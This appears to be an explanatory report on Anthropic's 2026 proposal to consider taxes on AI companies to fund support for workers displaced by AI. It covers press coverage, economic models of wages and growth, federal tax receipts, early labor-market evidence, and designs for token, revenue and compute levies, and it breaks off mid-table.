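# Anthropic's 2026 proposal to tax AI companies and support displaced workers

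## What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

On 10 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework, 14 pages of recommendations on how the US government should respond if AI puts large numbers of people out of work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, posted an essay on his own website the same day that covers some of the same ground. Both texts include taxes on AI companies as one possible way to fund support for people who lose their work to AI, but neither sets a rate or endorses a particular tax. Huamani (2026) covered the release for the Associated Press in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*. In its headline for the story the next morning, Fortune went further than either document, writing that Anthropic had proposed taxing itself to pay for "the jobs its AI destroys".

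Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to start Anthropic in 2021. The San Francisco company sells access to a family of AI models called Claude, and had recently announced that it was moving toward a first public sale of its shares. Amodei has warned about job losses from AI since at least 2025. He writes that he does so to give governments and companies time to prepare, and that Anthropic wants to prevent such losses where it can.

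Some terms recur in both documents. A model such as Claude reads and writes text in tokens, small chunks of data that are often a word or part of a word, and AI companies usually charge for their models by the token. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. A tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, profits, sales or, if a legislature so decided, tokens. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, such as shareholders. A displaced worker here is someone who has lost a job because AI now does the work. The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force (people who have a job or are looking for one) without a job, so it doesn't count people who have given up looking. Huamani notes that the latest US rate when Anthropic published was 4.3%.

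### The wording on tax

The essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is the briefer of the two on this subject. It covers five areas of policy and discusses tax in the second, between the safety testing of AI models and the approval of new medicines. Amodei starts from the old trade-off between growth and equality, which governments had to weigh against each other because growth was hard to achieve and taxes slowed it. Very capable AI might make growth fast and robust while leaving many people permanently out of work, and the difficulty would then be sharing the gains.

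Amodei orders the possible responses by the severity of the disruption. He starts with better statistics, followed by incentives that keep people employed. These include wage insurance, a temporary payment that covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. He would turn to long-term income support for a large part of the labor force only if job losses are large and AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. This support could take the form of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether they work or not. He writes that such mechanisms "could be financed through taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax".

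The essay contains nothing more about taxing AI companies. Amodei does not define "relevant companies". He presumably means the developers of AI models, though the phrase could also include the cloud companies that run the data centers, or any firm that replaces employees with software. His alternative, the capital gains tax, is a tax on profits from selling shares, property or other assets, and Congress could raise it without mentioning AI. He is far more definite in calling for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models. Anthropic released a legislative proposal for that testing the day the essay came out, but none for a tax.

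Anthropic's framework (2026) groups its recommendations into three tiers, based on how high unemployment has risen. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, the labor share and the number of people in the labor force, because jobs can get worse even if they don't disappear.

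| Tier | US unemployment | Main recommendations | Tax measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline economy | About 5% | Wider capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing | Tax credits for employers that keep and redeploy staff |
| 2. Recession-level disruption | About 10% | Expanded unemployment insurance, help for the hardest-hit industries, basic-needs payments | None named |
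| 3. Transformative disruption | Above historical peaks | Sustained income support, possibly a basic income or public wealth funds | New taxes, from a list of candidates |

The only tax measure in the first tier is a credit, spread over several years, for employers that adopt AI and move their staff into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. At the second tier, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that slow how quickly firms displace workers, provided they apply equally to every company. Such an incentive could in principle be a tax on automation, but Anthropic does not suggest one.

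One first-tier idea, capital accounts, comes close to a contribution from AI companies. These are investment accounts that the government opens for individuals with an initial deposit. The US has begun to do this for newborns, and Anthropic would extend the accounts in stages to all working-age adults and allow policymakers to fund them partly with shares in AI companies. Anthropic does not explain whether the government would buy those shares or the companies would hand them over. Requiring companies to hand them over would amount to a tax paid in stock.

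The proposal discusses new taxes only in its last pages, under the third tier. If unemployment rose fast and far, Anthropic would regard borrowing to pay for income support as the textbook response, as in an ordinary recession. Anthropic thinks new taxes would become necessary if the job losses turned out to be structural, so that the economy kept growing while a large part of the workforce stayed out of work. The present system taxes labor more heavily than capital, so as income moved from workers to owners, the government would collect a shrinking share of a growing economy while the cost of support rose. "We will need new revenue sources", the company writes of that situation. If mass displacement coincided with inflation or a fiscal crisis, which it considers a worse case, it would give priority to reforms that need no new spending.

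Then comes the list, with a disclaimer in front of it. Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the third tier and names only candidates that may become necessary. The possible sources of revenue are:

- a higher capital gains tax;
- broad-based consumption taxes, which a government charges on what people buy;
- levies on AI use, with tokens, compute or revenue as the measure;
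- taxes on the digital sector, which would fund payments that Anthropic calls "digital dividends".

Of these four, only the levies on AI use and the taxes on the digital sector would single out companies like Anthropic. Congress could therefore follow the framework closely, even in the worst scenario it covers, and still pass no tax aimed at AI companies. Anthropic does not rank the options. It says that some of the mechanisms it is studying are more promising than others, but not which ones. It also says that broad approaches are simpler, while those tied to displacement are more precise but harder to administer.

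Anthropic comes closest to a commitment at the end of the passage, where it writes that, whatever the tax base, "we are ready and willing to pay our fair share". It adds that if AI companies earn transformative returns, they have an obligation to see that others benefit broadly. It does not say how much would be fair. Companies must pay legally imposed taxes whether they are willing or not, so the statement matters mainly as a hint of how Anthropic would behave while Congress was writing such a law, and Anthropic makes no explicit promise about that. The framework contains no tax rate, collection method, revenue estimate or draft bill.

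The web page that introduces the framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is firmer. It says "We'll need new sources of tax revenue", though again only for unprecedented unemployment. The company also says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and it pledges $350 million for research and a fellowship program, a voluntary contribution separate from any tax. Anthropic's general policy page, *Policy*, describes the framework as an initial one that the company is ready to change, and its passage on work does not mention taxes.

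### What the headlines got right and wrong

Fortune's headline has some basis, since Anthropic included levies on AI use in its list and wrote that it was willing to pay them. But "proposed" is too strong, because Anthropic expressly declined to advocate such levies, and "itself" is too narrow, because the taxes listed would fall on a whole sector or the whole economy. "The jobs its AI destroys" is also misleading, because it suggests a company paying for the damage done by its own product. Under the framework, the trigger is the national unemployment rate, and a displaced worker's support would not depend on which company's model had taken over the job.

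The story is more careful than its headline. Huamani gives the condition about a permanent fall in the demand for labor, quotes "relevant companies", includes the capital gains alternative and points out that Anthropic left the third level of unemployment unspecified. But the story omits the levies on AI use, which would have best supported the headline. Other outlets ran the same reporting under the Associated Press title *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026). That title is accurate about the pledge, but people who read only the headline would not have learned that Anthropic had raised the subject of taxes.

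"Floats," in the title of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), is about right for what Amodei did. But the article's first sentence says he called on governments to tax AI companies, which is more than he wrote. His conditions appear two paragraphs later.

In Taiwan, the headline of TechNews' *如果 AI 終使失業率高達 25% 怎麼辦* (2026) refers to unemployment reaching 25%, a figure Anthropic does not give. It may come from the Great Depression, when US unemployment peaked at roughly 25% in 1933 by the usual estimate. That is a fair guess at what "historical peaks" means, but the official monthly statistics, which go back only to the 1940s, peak at just under 15%, in April 2020. The 2020 spike was brief, and Anthropic writes of unemployment "at levels never before sustained", so it is unclear from either figure where the third tier begins.

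Some coverage hardly dealt with the economic side. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* led with the safety framework that Anthropic published alongside the economic one, and mentioned fines tied to a company's global revenue. Those fines would punish violations of safety rules and are unrelated to supporting displaced workers, though they could be mistaken for a levy on AI revenue. The best short account is Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, which lists capital accounts and wage insurance for now, more unemployment insurance in a recession, and new tax bases "only under unprecedented unemployment levels".

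### Earlier versions of the idea

Amodei had been suggesting a tax of this kind for a year, and the earliest version was more concrete than anything in the June documents. In a 28 May 2025 interview with Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. One remedy he suggested was a "token tax", which, despite its name, would apply to revenue rather than the number of tokens. Each time someone used a model and the AI company made money from it, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government, which would redistribute it in some way. He said this was obviously not in his economic interest but thought it a reasonable solution. He also expected the answer to involve "taxes on people like me", so he was considering taxes on wealthy individuals as well as companies.

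The 3% figure appears in neither the essay nor the framework. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) repeated it in September without a date, in the same paragraph as Amodei's views on new tax revenue and shared ownership, so a reader could easily take it for part of the June proposal.

By September 2025 Amodei was vaguer, and this time he gave no rate for the tax. At an Axios conference in Washington, he said he suspected the government would need to step in and provide for people, especially during a transition. According to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025), he then mentioned the tax as something he had suggested before, saying "maybe you might want to tax the AI companies".

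The company took up the subject the following month. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), a post of 14 October, presents nine policy ideas, most of which came from outside economists and researchers or from members of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anthropic arranged them in three groups:

- For nearly all scenarios: training grants, tax incentives to retain and retrain workers, the closing of corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centers and power lines.
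- For moderate scenarios: an assistance program for displaced workers, and taxes on compute or on the generation of tokens.
- For fast-moving scenarios: national wealth funds with stakes in AI, a value-added tax (a consumption tax that the other G7 countries already have), and new revenue structures such as a low-rate tax on business wealth.

The idea of taxing compute or tokens came from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia. Korinek also sits on Anthropic's council. Anthropic wrote that such taxes "deserve serious study", even though they would directly affect its revenue and profits. It also cautioned that the nine ideas were not necessarily its positions.

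In the October post, taxes on compute and tokens belonged to the moderate group, which Anthropic described as measurable wage declines and job losses for large portions of the workforce. The post also mentioned taxes on AI as possible funding for the training grants, which are in the mildest group, and for the assistance program. That program's designers would start it at about $700 million a year and, if it had to grow, might fund it by taxing the AI revenue of very highly valued firms. By June, all of these taxes were in the top tier. This is weak evidence of a retreat, because the October groups have no unemployment thresholds and so don't correspond exactly to the June tiers, and because Anthropic had not adopted the October ideas. But the economy would have to get considerably worse under the June framework than under the October post before the taxes came up for discussion.

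Amodei returned to taxation in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, this time on moral grounds. Most of the essay is about other dangers of AI, but it gives five defenses against job loss: better data, the way AI companies work with their customers, employers' care for their own staff, private giving and, last, taxation. Amodei argues that private action will not be enough for a problem of this size, and that progressive taxation is the natural response to an enormous economy with extreme inequality. The tax could be general or target AI companies in particular.

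He adds that he does not support poorly designed taxes, and elsewhere in the essay he counts poorly designed wealth taxes among the public demands that miss the real problem. He does not describe what a well-designed tax would look like. His practical argument to billionaires is that if they do not support a good version, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

The January essay's condition is extreme inequality, with no unemployment figure attached. The June 2026 framework added an unemployment threshold and set it high. In May 2025, Amodei had suggested the token tax as a response to unemployment of 10–20%. If "historical peaks" in the framework refers to 1933, unemployment could reach 20% and still be below the tier in which Anthropic considers new taxes.

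Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, also makes no proposal. In *Anthropic首席经济学家：AI或让劳动收入占比暴跌，未来要征“Token税”？*, an item from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, he says consumption taxes, a value-added tax and a token tax are options for the future but need more research.

Three House Democrats, Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee, introduced a bill in the summer of 2026 that includes the kind of numbers Anthropic left out. It would tax major AI companies either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever yields more. Those rates would apply while unemployment is at 5% or less and increase as unemployment rises. With unemployment near its June level, the tax would apply from the start, while Anthropic's framework contains no new tax under those conditions. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic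 did not respond when Fortune asked whether it supported the AI taxes before Congress.

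## Why economic growth might not reach workers or the treasury

Amodei bases his case for new taxes on an unusual forecast that the economy will boom while many people can't find work. In an ordinary recession, output and employment fall together, and growth later restores jobs and tax receipts. If growth no longer restored them, waiting for a recovery wouldn't help.

Amodei gives his reasoning in a few paragraphs of the June essay. As a series of steps, it runs roughly like this:

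1. AI may come to do most cognitive tasks far better than people, which would make it a more general substitute for human workers than any earlier technology.
2. The same abilities would speed up science, technology and business operations, and AI could help to build better AI, so growth may be very fast.
3. Because AI would replace so much work so quickly, the labor market might not recover, and most of the new income would go to the owners of capital.
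4. The hard problem for governments would then be sharing the gains, since growth would take care of itself.

Amodei leaves the step about owners partly implicit, writing of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting" without saying who ends up with the money. He also hedges throughout, and calls large and lasting job loss "a decent possibility". The steps are less independent than they look, because an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work would produce both the fast growth and the trouble for workers. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether such an AI is near and whether people would still find other work.

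### Whether people would find other work

Economists' standard reply to fears about automation is that there is no fixed amount of work to go around, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei accepts this as a description of the past. Machines first made farmers more productive. Then they took over parts of the job, which left farmers free to do more of the rest. When a machine does 90% of a task, a person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Farm employment eventually collapsed. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and a low single-digit percentage do now. But the farmers' descendants moved into factories and then offices, and wages rose with the economy.

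Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat, for four reasons. One is speed, since AI went in two years from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. Another is breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a person who loses one of them can normally move to another, but not if AI takes over all three at once. He also thinks AI is advancing within each field from the work of less able people to that of more able people, which would put workers at a disadvantage because of their ability, something retraining can't change. Finally, older machines left tasks that people could still do, whereas AI developers look for the tasks a model can't do and train the next one to do them.

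Amodei concedes that the speed of AI progress alone is only a reason to expect a painful transition. The claim that job losses could be permanent depends on the breadth of AI's abilities, because an AI with the general cognitive profile of a person would also be good at whatever new jobs the economy created. Anthropic concludes in its framework that if AI becomes a general substitute for labor, realistic amounts of retraining and job matching may not restore full employment.

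Amodei then takes up four objections. The most practical is that businesses adopt technology slowly, and Anthropic's own usage data support it. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), an Anthropic study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, compared the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up with those for which people were using Claude at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure was 94% and the actual figure was 33%. The gap somewhat overstates the delay, because the study counted only Claude and gave half weight to uses in which a person stays involved. Amodei answers that slow adoption only delays the effects, and that startups built around AI may displace the firms that lag.

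He answers the suggestion that people will move into physical work by arguing that machines already do much of it and that AI will speed up the development of robots. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, but he doubts there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone.

The last objection, comparative advantage, is the most theoretical. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing takes time away from operating. By the same logic, people would keep some work even if AI were better at everything, as long as AI could be used more productively on other tasks. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even tiny transaction costs could make the trade not worthwhile, and that wages could be very low even if the trade still happens. His point about wages seems stronger, because comparative advantage implies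 that some trade is worthwhile but doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on.

### How fast the economy might grow

Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could sustain growth of 10–20% a year, which would make an economy 2.6 to 6.2 times its original size after ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, however, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%.

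He approximates the gain for the whole economy by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. He lowered his first estimate because the early experiments had tested AI on easy-to-learn tasks with clear right answers, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones.

Acemoglu's estimate has barely changed since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with AI profitably automating around 5% of tasks, which implies an average saving of about 11% per affected task. Acemoglu put the resulting rise in GDP at 1% to 1.5% over the whole decade. At Amodei's lower figure, GDP would rise by more than that in about two months.

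The economics in the two forecasts are closer than their numbers, because Acemoglu and Amodei mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially everything a person can, and that he doubts it is near. Amodei thinks it may be only a year or two away. Acemoglu's estimate is out of date on this question, because he first circulated the paper in 2024 and took his inputs from studies of still earlier models. According to Amodei's essay, AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies. A low share of *profitably* automated tasks is easier to defend, since use of AI lags far behind its abilities, but it is odd to hold that share fixed for ten years.

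Acemoglu also predicts that AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from labor, and he finds no evidence that it will reduce inequality among workers. He sees the best hope in new tasks that people could not do before, but in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* he says that nobody yet knows where those will come from. If he is right about both growth and inequality, governments would still have to deal with inequality, but with very little new income to distribute.

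### How output can rise while wages collapse

Amodei doesn't model the link between automation and wages. For that, Anthropic's framework cites *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek, a member of Anthropic's advisory council, and Donghyun Suh. The paper treats all work as a collection of very small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. In the model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing power, and only people can do the rest. That threshold rises every year.

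The tasks complement each other, so the economy needs some of each. Automation therefore raises wages at first, because when machines produce plenty of one thing, the tasks still done by people become the bottleneck and people can charge more for them. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need, and the surplus workers have to compete with machines at jobs that machines do equally well. From then on, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital doing the same job.

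With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the formula for output before that point reduces to

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Y is output, A is the general level of productivity, K is capital, L is labor and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. They start with Φ at about 61%, K at 4.6, L at 1 and A at 0.5. Output is then 2.14 and the wage 1.40, which gives workers 66% of national income, close to the traditional figure for advanced economies. Now let machines do 82% of tasks and leave everything else unchanged. Output rises by 31%, to 2.80, while the wage falls by 64%, to 0.50. The labor share drops to 18%, even though people remain indispensable for almost a fifth of all tasks.

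That calculation holds capital fixed. In real economies, high returns lead people to invest, and more machines make human work scarce again, which pushes wages back up. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate it under four sets of assumptions.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
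| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks very soon, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, which is inside Amodei's range, so a consistent model can combine his growth rate with a wage collapse. The model doesn't show that this is likely. Its 5- and 20-year horizons come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The result also depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh think there might be, because the brain has finite computing capacity, but if there are enough ever harder tasks, wages can rise forever. In *Economic Policy Challenges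 for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes that because the possible outcomes vary so widely, policy should be able to adapt as events unfold, which is also the logic of Anthropic's tiers.

Korinek and Suh also apply their model to the hope that new jobs will replace old ones. They argue that a new occupation is usually a new combination of old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, combines deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can already do each part, a new combination gives people no protection. Amodei makes the same point about breadth, but less carefully.

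Several of the extensions could help workers or hurt them. Society might reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even after machines could do them, and enough such jobs would keep wages growing. Automating research would raise the returns to labor as well as to capital. But if production also depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages do worse even under the mild business-as-usual assumptions, peaking after about 10 years in one simulation.

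Everyone in the model keeps working, so the damage appears as low pay rather than unemployment, which Anthropic's tiers mainly depend on. The model also has a single representative household that owns all the capital. That household loses its wages but gains more from its machines, so it ends up richer. Wages can therefore collapse without making anyone poor if people own enough capital, which makes the step in Amodei's argument about who gets the gains a claim about who owns the capital.

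Amodei expects ownership to be extremely concentrated. He imagines AI companies, chipmakers and the firms that build on them taking in about $3 trillion of revenue a year and being worth $30 trillion, with personal fortunes in the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's wealth, the usual benchmark for the Gilded Age, was about 2% of US GDP. AI would probably enrich owners as a group if it replaced labor on a large scale, but it is much less certain that the owners of AI companies would keep the gains. Competition could push down the price of AI, shifting the gains to the firms that use it and their customers. Korinek and Suh find that computing power might earn very high returns for a while, but no more than other kinds of capital once there is enough of it. A tax aimed only at today's AI companies could therefore miss much of the income.

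### What happens to tax revenue

If income shifts from workers to owners, the government could also lose revenue, because it taxes wages differently from income on capital. A hypothetical example shows how.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers receive 60 and pay 25% of it in tax, and owners of capital receive 40 and pay 10%. The government collects 15 from workers and 4 from owners, a total of 19. Then AI raises output to 150 while workers' share falls to 20%. At the same tax rates, workers now receive 30 and pay 7.5, and owners receive 120 and pay 12. Total revenue is 19.5, less than 3% higher than before, even though output has grown by 50%.

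Under these made-up rates, revenue always equals output multiplied by 10% plus 15% of the labor share, which makes it easy to try other cases:

| Illustrative case | Output | Labor share | Revenue | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 19.0 | 19% |
| Growth on Acemoglu's scale | 101.5 | 59% | 19.1 | 19% |
| Moderate boom, large shift to capital | 130 | 20% | 16.9 | 13% |
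| The main example | 150 | 20% | 19.5 | 13% |
| 10% growth a year for ten years | 259 | 20% | 33.7 | 13% |

If the labor share falls to 20%, output has to grow by about 46% to keep revenue where it was, and with less growth the government collects less than before. If growth is as fast as Amodei expects, revenue rises a great deal even at the old tax rates, and the only problem is that it grows much less than the economy. The worst case for the treasury is a large shift of income from labor to capital combined with weak growth.

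This helps to reconcile two statements in the June documents. Amodei writes in the essay that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity", while Anthropic warns in the framework that the present system would capture a shrinking share of a growing economy. Both are true of the main example. Owners' income triples, which enlarges the tax base, but existing rates collect little of it. Restoring revenue to 19% of output would require raising the tax on capital income from 10% to 17.5%. Amodei's sentence leaves out that Congress would have to change the law, which is the hard part politically.

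Even steady tax revenue would not be enough, because workers would need much more support. In the example, their income after tax falls from 45 to 22.5, while the government has only 0.5 more to spend. The gains go to owners, whose income after tax rises from 36 to 108.

Anthropic acknowledges that rapid productivity growth has historically enlarged the tax base and improved public finances, but warns about what happens if workers don't share in the growth this time. It relies on work by Korinek and Lockwood for the claim that the US taxes labor more heavily than capital. The 25% and 10% in the example are illustrative, not estimates, because the size of the real gap depends on what one counts as income from capital and which taxes one assigns to it.

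Official receipts do show how heavily the federal government depends on pay. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), it collected $3,320 billion in the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year, from October to April:

| Source | Receipts, October–April | Share of total | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | $1,760 billion | 53% | +5% |
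| Payroll taxes | $1,071 billion | 32% | +5% |
| Corporate income taxes | $197 billion | 6% | −23% |

Customs duties and smaller sources made up the rest. Payroll taxes, which mainly fund Social Security and Medicare, brought in more than five times as much as corporate income taxes. Individual income taxes fall on both wages and investment income, so the table doesn't cleanly separate taxes on labor from taxes on capital. Withholding, mostly from paychecks, is a better indication of labor's share. It brought in $2,228 billion, about two thirds of all federal receipts.

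Corporate tax receipts continued to fall during the AI investment boom. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) put the drop at $86 billion, or 24%, over nine months, while total receipts rose by $142 billion. A tax law passed in 2025 probably explains much of the drop, since it lets companies deduct spending on equipment and research at once instead of over several years, so it would be a mistake to treat the drop as the erosion that Anthropic warns of. Still, it shows that heavy investment in AI can coincide with lower corporate tax receipts, at least for a time. The erosion in the worked example would have to start with the taxes that depend on wages, and those were still growing.

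The nine-month deficit was $1.37 trillion. Anthropic cites high deficits in its framework as a reason the government might have little room in its budget for large programs when it needs them.

### What the job figures show so far

Evidence on employment can show whether anything like the predicted displacement has begun, though it can't settle an argument about future AI. In January Amodei agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. His 2025 warning about entry-level white-collar jobs covers the period up to 2030.

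The clearest sign of trouble is in employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

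The shortfall has grown from 15% a year earlier, by the same measure. (Older versions of the study gave 13% and 16%, but those figures aren't comparable with the 19% because their method also adjusted for what was happening at each firm.) The shortfall came from less hiring rather than more dismissals, since separations fell at least as much for young people in the most exposed jobs as for those in the least exposed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

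Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data. Between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, they found a gap of about 18 percentage points for young workers. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation made the biggest difference, cutting the gap to 9 points. Adding interest rates and remote work left 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Employers may have become less willing to hire young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may do the kind of work that young graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The data can't yet separate these explanations, but interest rates are a poor explanation,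 because the gap kept widening long after they peaked.

Even on the most alarming reading of this evidence, AI is not yet replacing workers in general. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% from November 2022, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, but still complements the know-how that comes with experience. Amodei expects AI to acquire that know-how too, but until it does, the gap is more between beginners and experienced staff than between labor and capital.

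Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI with the 30% of workers whose jobs had no measured exposure. Any change in the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates since ChatGPT appeared was too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison could detect a change of around one percentage point, so it rules out a slump among exposed workers on the scale of the Great Recession, which would have doubled their unemployment rate from 3% to 6%. It doesn't rule out a milder slump, or a rise in unemployment that affected everyone equally.

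They did find that people aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result is only just statistically significant. The payroll data show a change in the same direction. But some of the young people who weren't hired may have found other work, stayed in the jobs they had or gone back to school.

Other studies have mixed findings. Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, who tracked the mix of occupations in the US in 2025 and saw nothing remarkable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI in California. Fortune (2026) reported that McCrory published a post in July 2026 arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune contrasted this with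 Amodei's warnings, but a forecast of large job losses by 2030 is compatible with a finding of no large losses by mid-2026.

The official unemployment rate has fallen from 4.3% when Anthropic published its framework to 4.0% in November 2026, the latest month available. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and that the rate declined because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. Over the past year, the labor force has shrunk by a million. Hourly pay rose by 3% over twelve months while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought less.

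AI may not have much to do with any of this. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is, by most estimates, enough to keep unemployment from rising. But the unemployment rate could miss the kind of damage that the November payroll data suggest, because it wouldn't count a graduate who can't get a first job and stops looking or goes back to school instead.

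## Taxes on AI use: tokens, revenue and computing power

In its framework, Anthropic lists tokens, compute and revenue as possible bases for a tax on AI use, but it doesn't explain how each tax would work. Members of Congress and researchers have worked out much of the detail, some of them before Anthropic published its framework.

Taxes on AI use could raise money sooner than a tax on profits. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, as Ramzanali notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a catalog of options from Vanderbilt University. A tax on use would apply from the first sale. Casar (2026) makes this a main argument for his plan in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, saying the tax would work even if employers dismissed people before the AI companies made a profit.

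### What the government would measure

| Levy | What it measures | Who files | When it falls due | Main ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge per token | Number of tokens a model reads and writes | The AI company, or the cloud company that runs its model | With each sale, or on a regular return | Report fewer tokens, or run a model in-house |
| Share of AI revenue | What customers pay for AI | The AI company | On a regular return, with or without a profit | Bundle AI with other products, or sell cheaply to an affiliate |
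| Charge on compute | Calculations, chips, electricity or a data center's receipts | Usually the data center operator | As the facility runs or earns money | Use computing power more efficiently, or move it abroad |

A charge per token is imprecise because a token isn't a standard unit. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, so the same sentence might come to 20 tokens in one model and 30 in another. The count also depends on the language, so a flat charge would cost speakers of some languages more for the same message. A developer could also lower its tax by packing more text into each token. In *Position*, an Oxford paper that argues for more research on token taxes, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) would vary the rate by language and model family to account for these differences. They worry less about developers changing their tokenizers, because they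 think the tax would reward efficient tokenizers that save energy.

Revenue is easier to audit, since companies already keep accounts of it, but it is hard to decide which revenue comes from AI. If a software company sells word processing, storage and an AI assistant for one monthly price, it can attribute most of that price to the storage. It can also sell AI to its own subsidiary for very little and take the profit elsewhere. A revenue tax needs rules for both cases.

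A tax on computing power could apply to the calculations that chips perform (floating-point operations, or FLOPs), the chips themselves, the electricity they use, or what data centers earn. Some of these taxes would cover more than AI use. A tax on calculations would apply while a company was training a model that nobody had used yet, and a tax on data centers would also fall on email, films and bank records unless the law exempted them.

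When the tax is due depends on its design. Companies generally report federal excise taxes, which apply to particular goods or activities, every quarter. Casar's bill would instead create an annual tax, and Irwin and colleagues would add the tax to each customer's bill.

### What happens when the price of tokens falls

The choice between a fixed charge per token and a percentage of revenue matters a great deal if prices change quickly. Suppose an AI company sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million. A tax of 30 cents per million tokens and a tax of 3% of revenue would each raise $30 million. If the price then fell to $1 per million and the company sold the same number of tokens, the fixed charge would still raise $30 million, but the percentage tax would raise only $3 million.

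| | Before | After, with the same use | After, with ten times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Revenue | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
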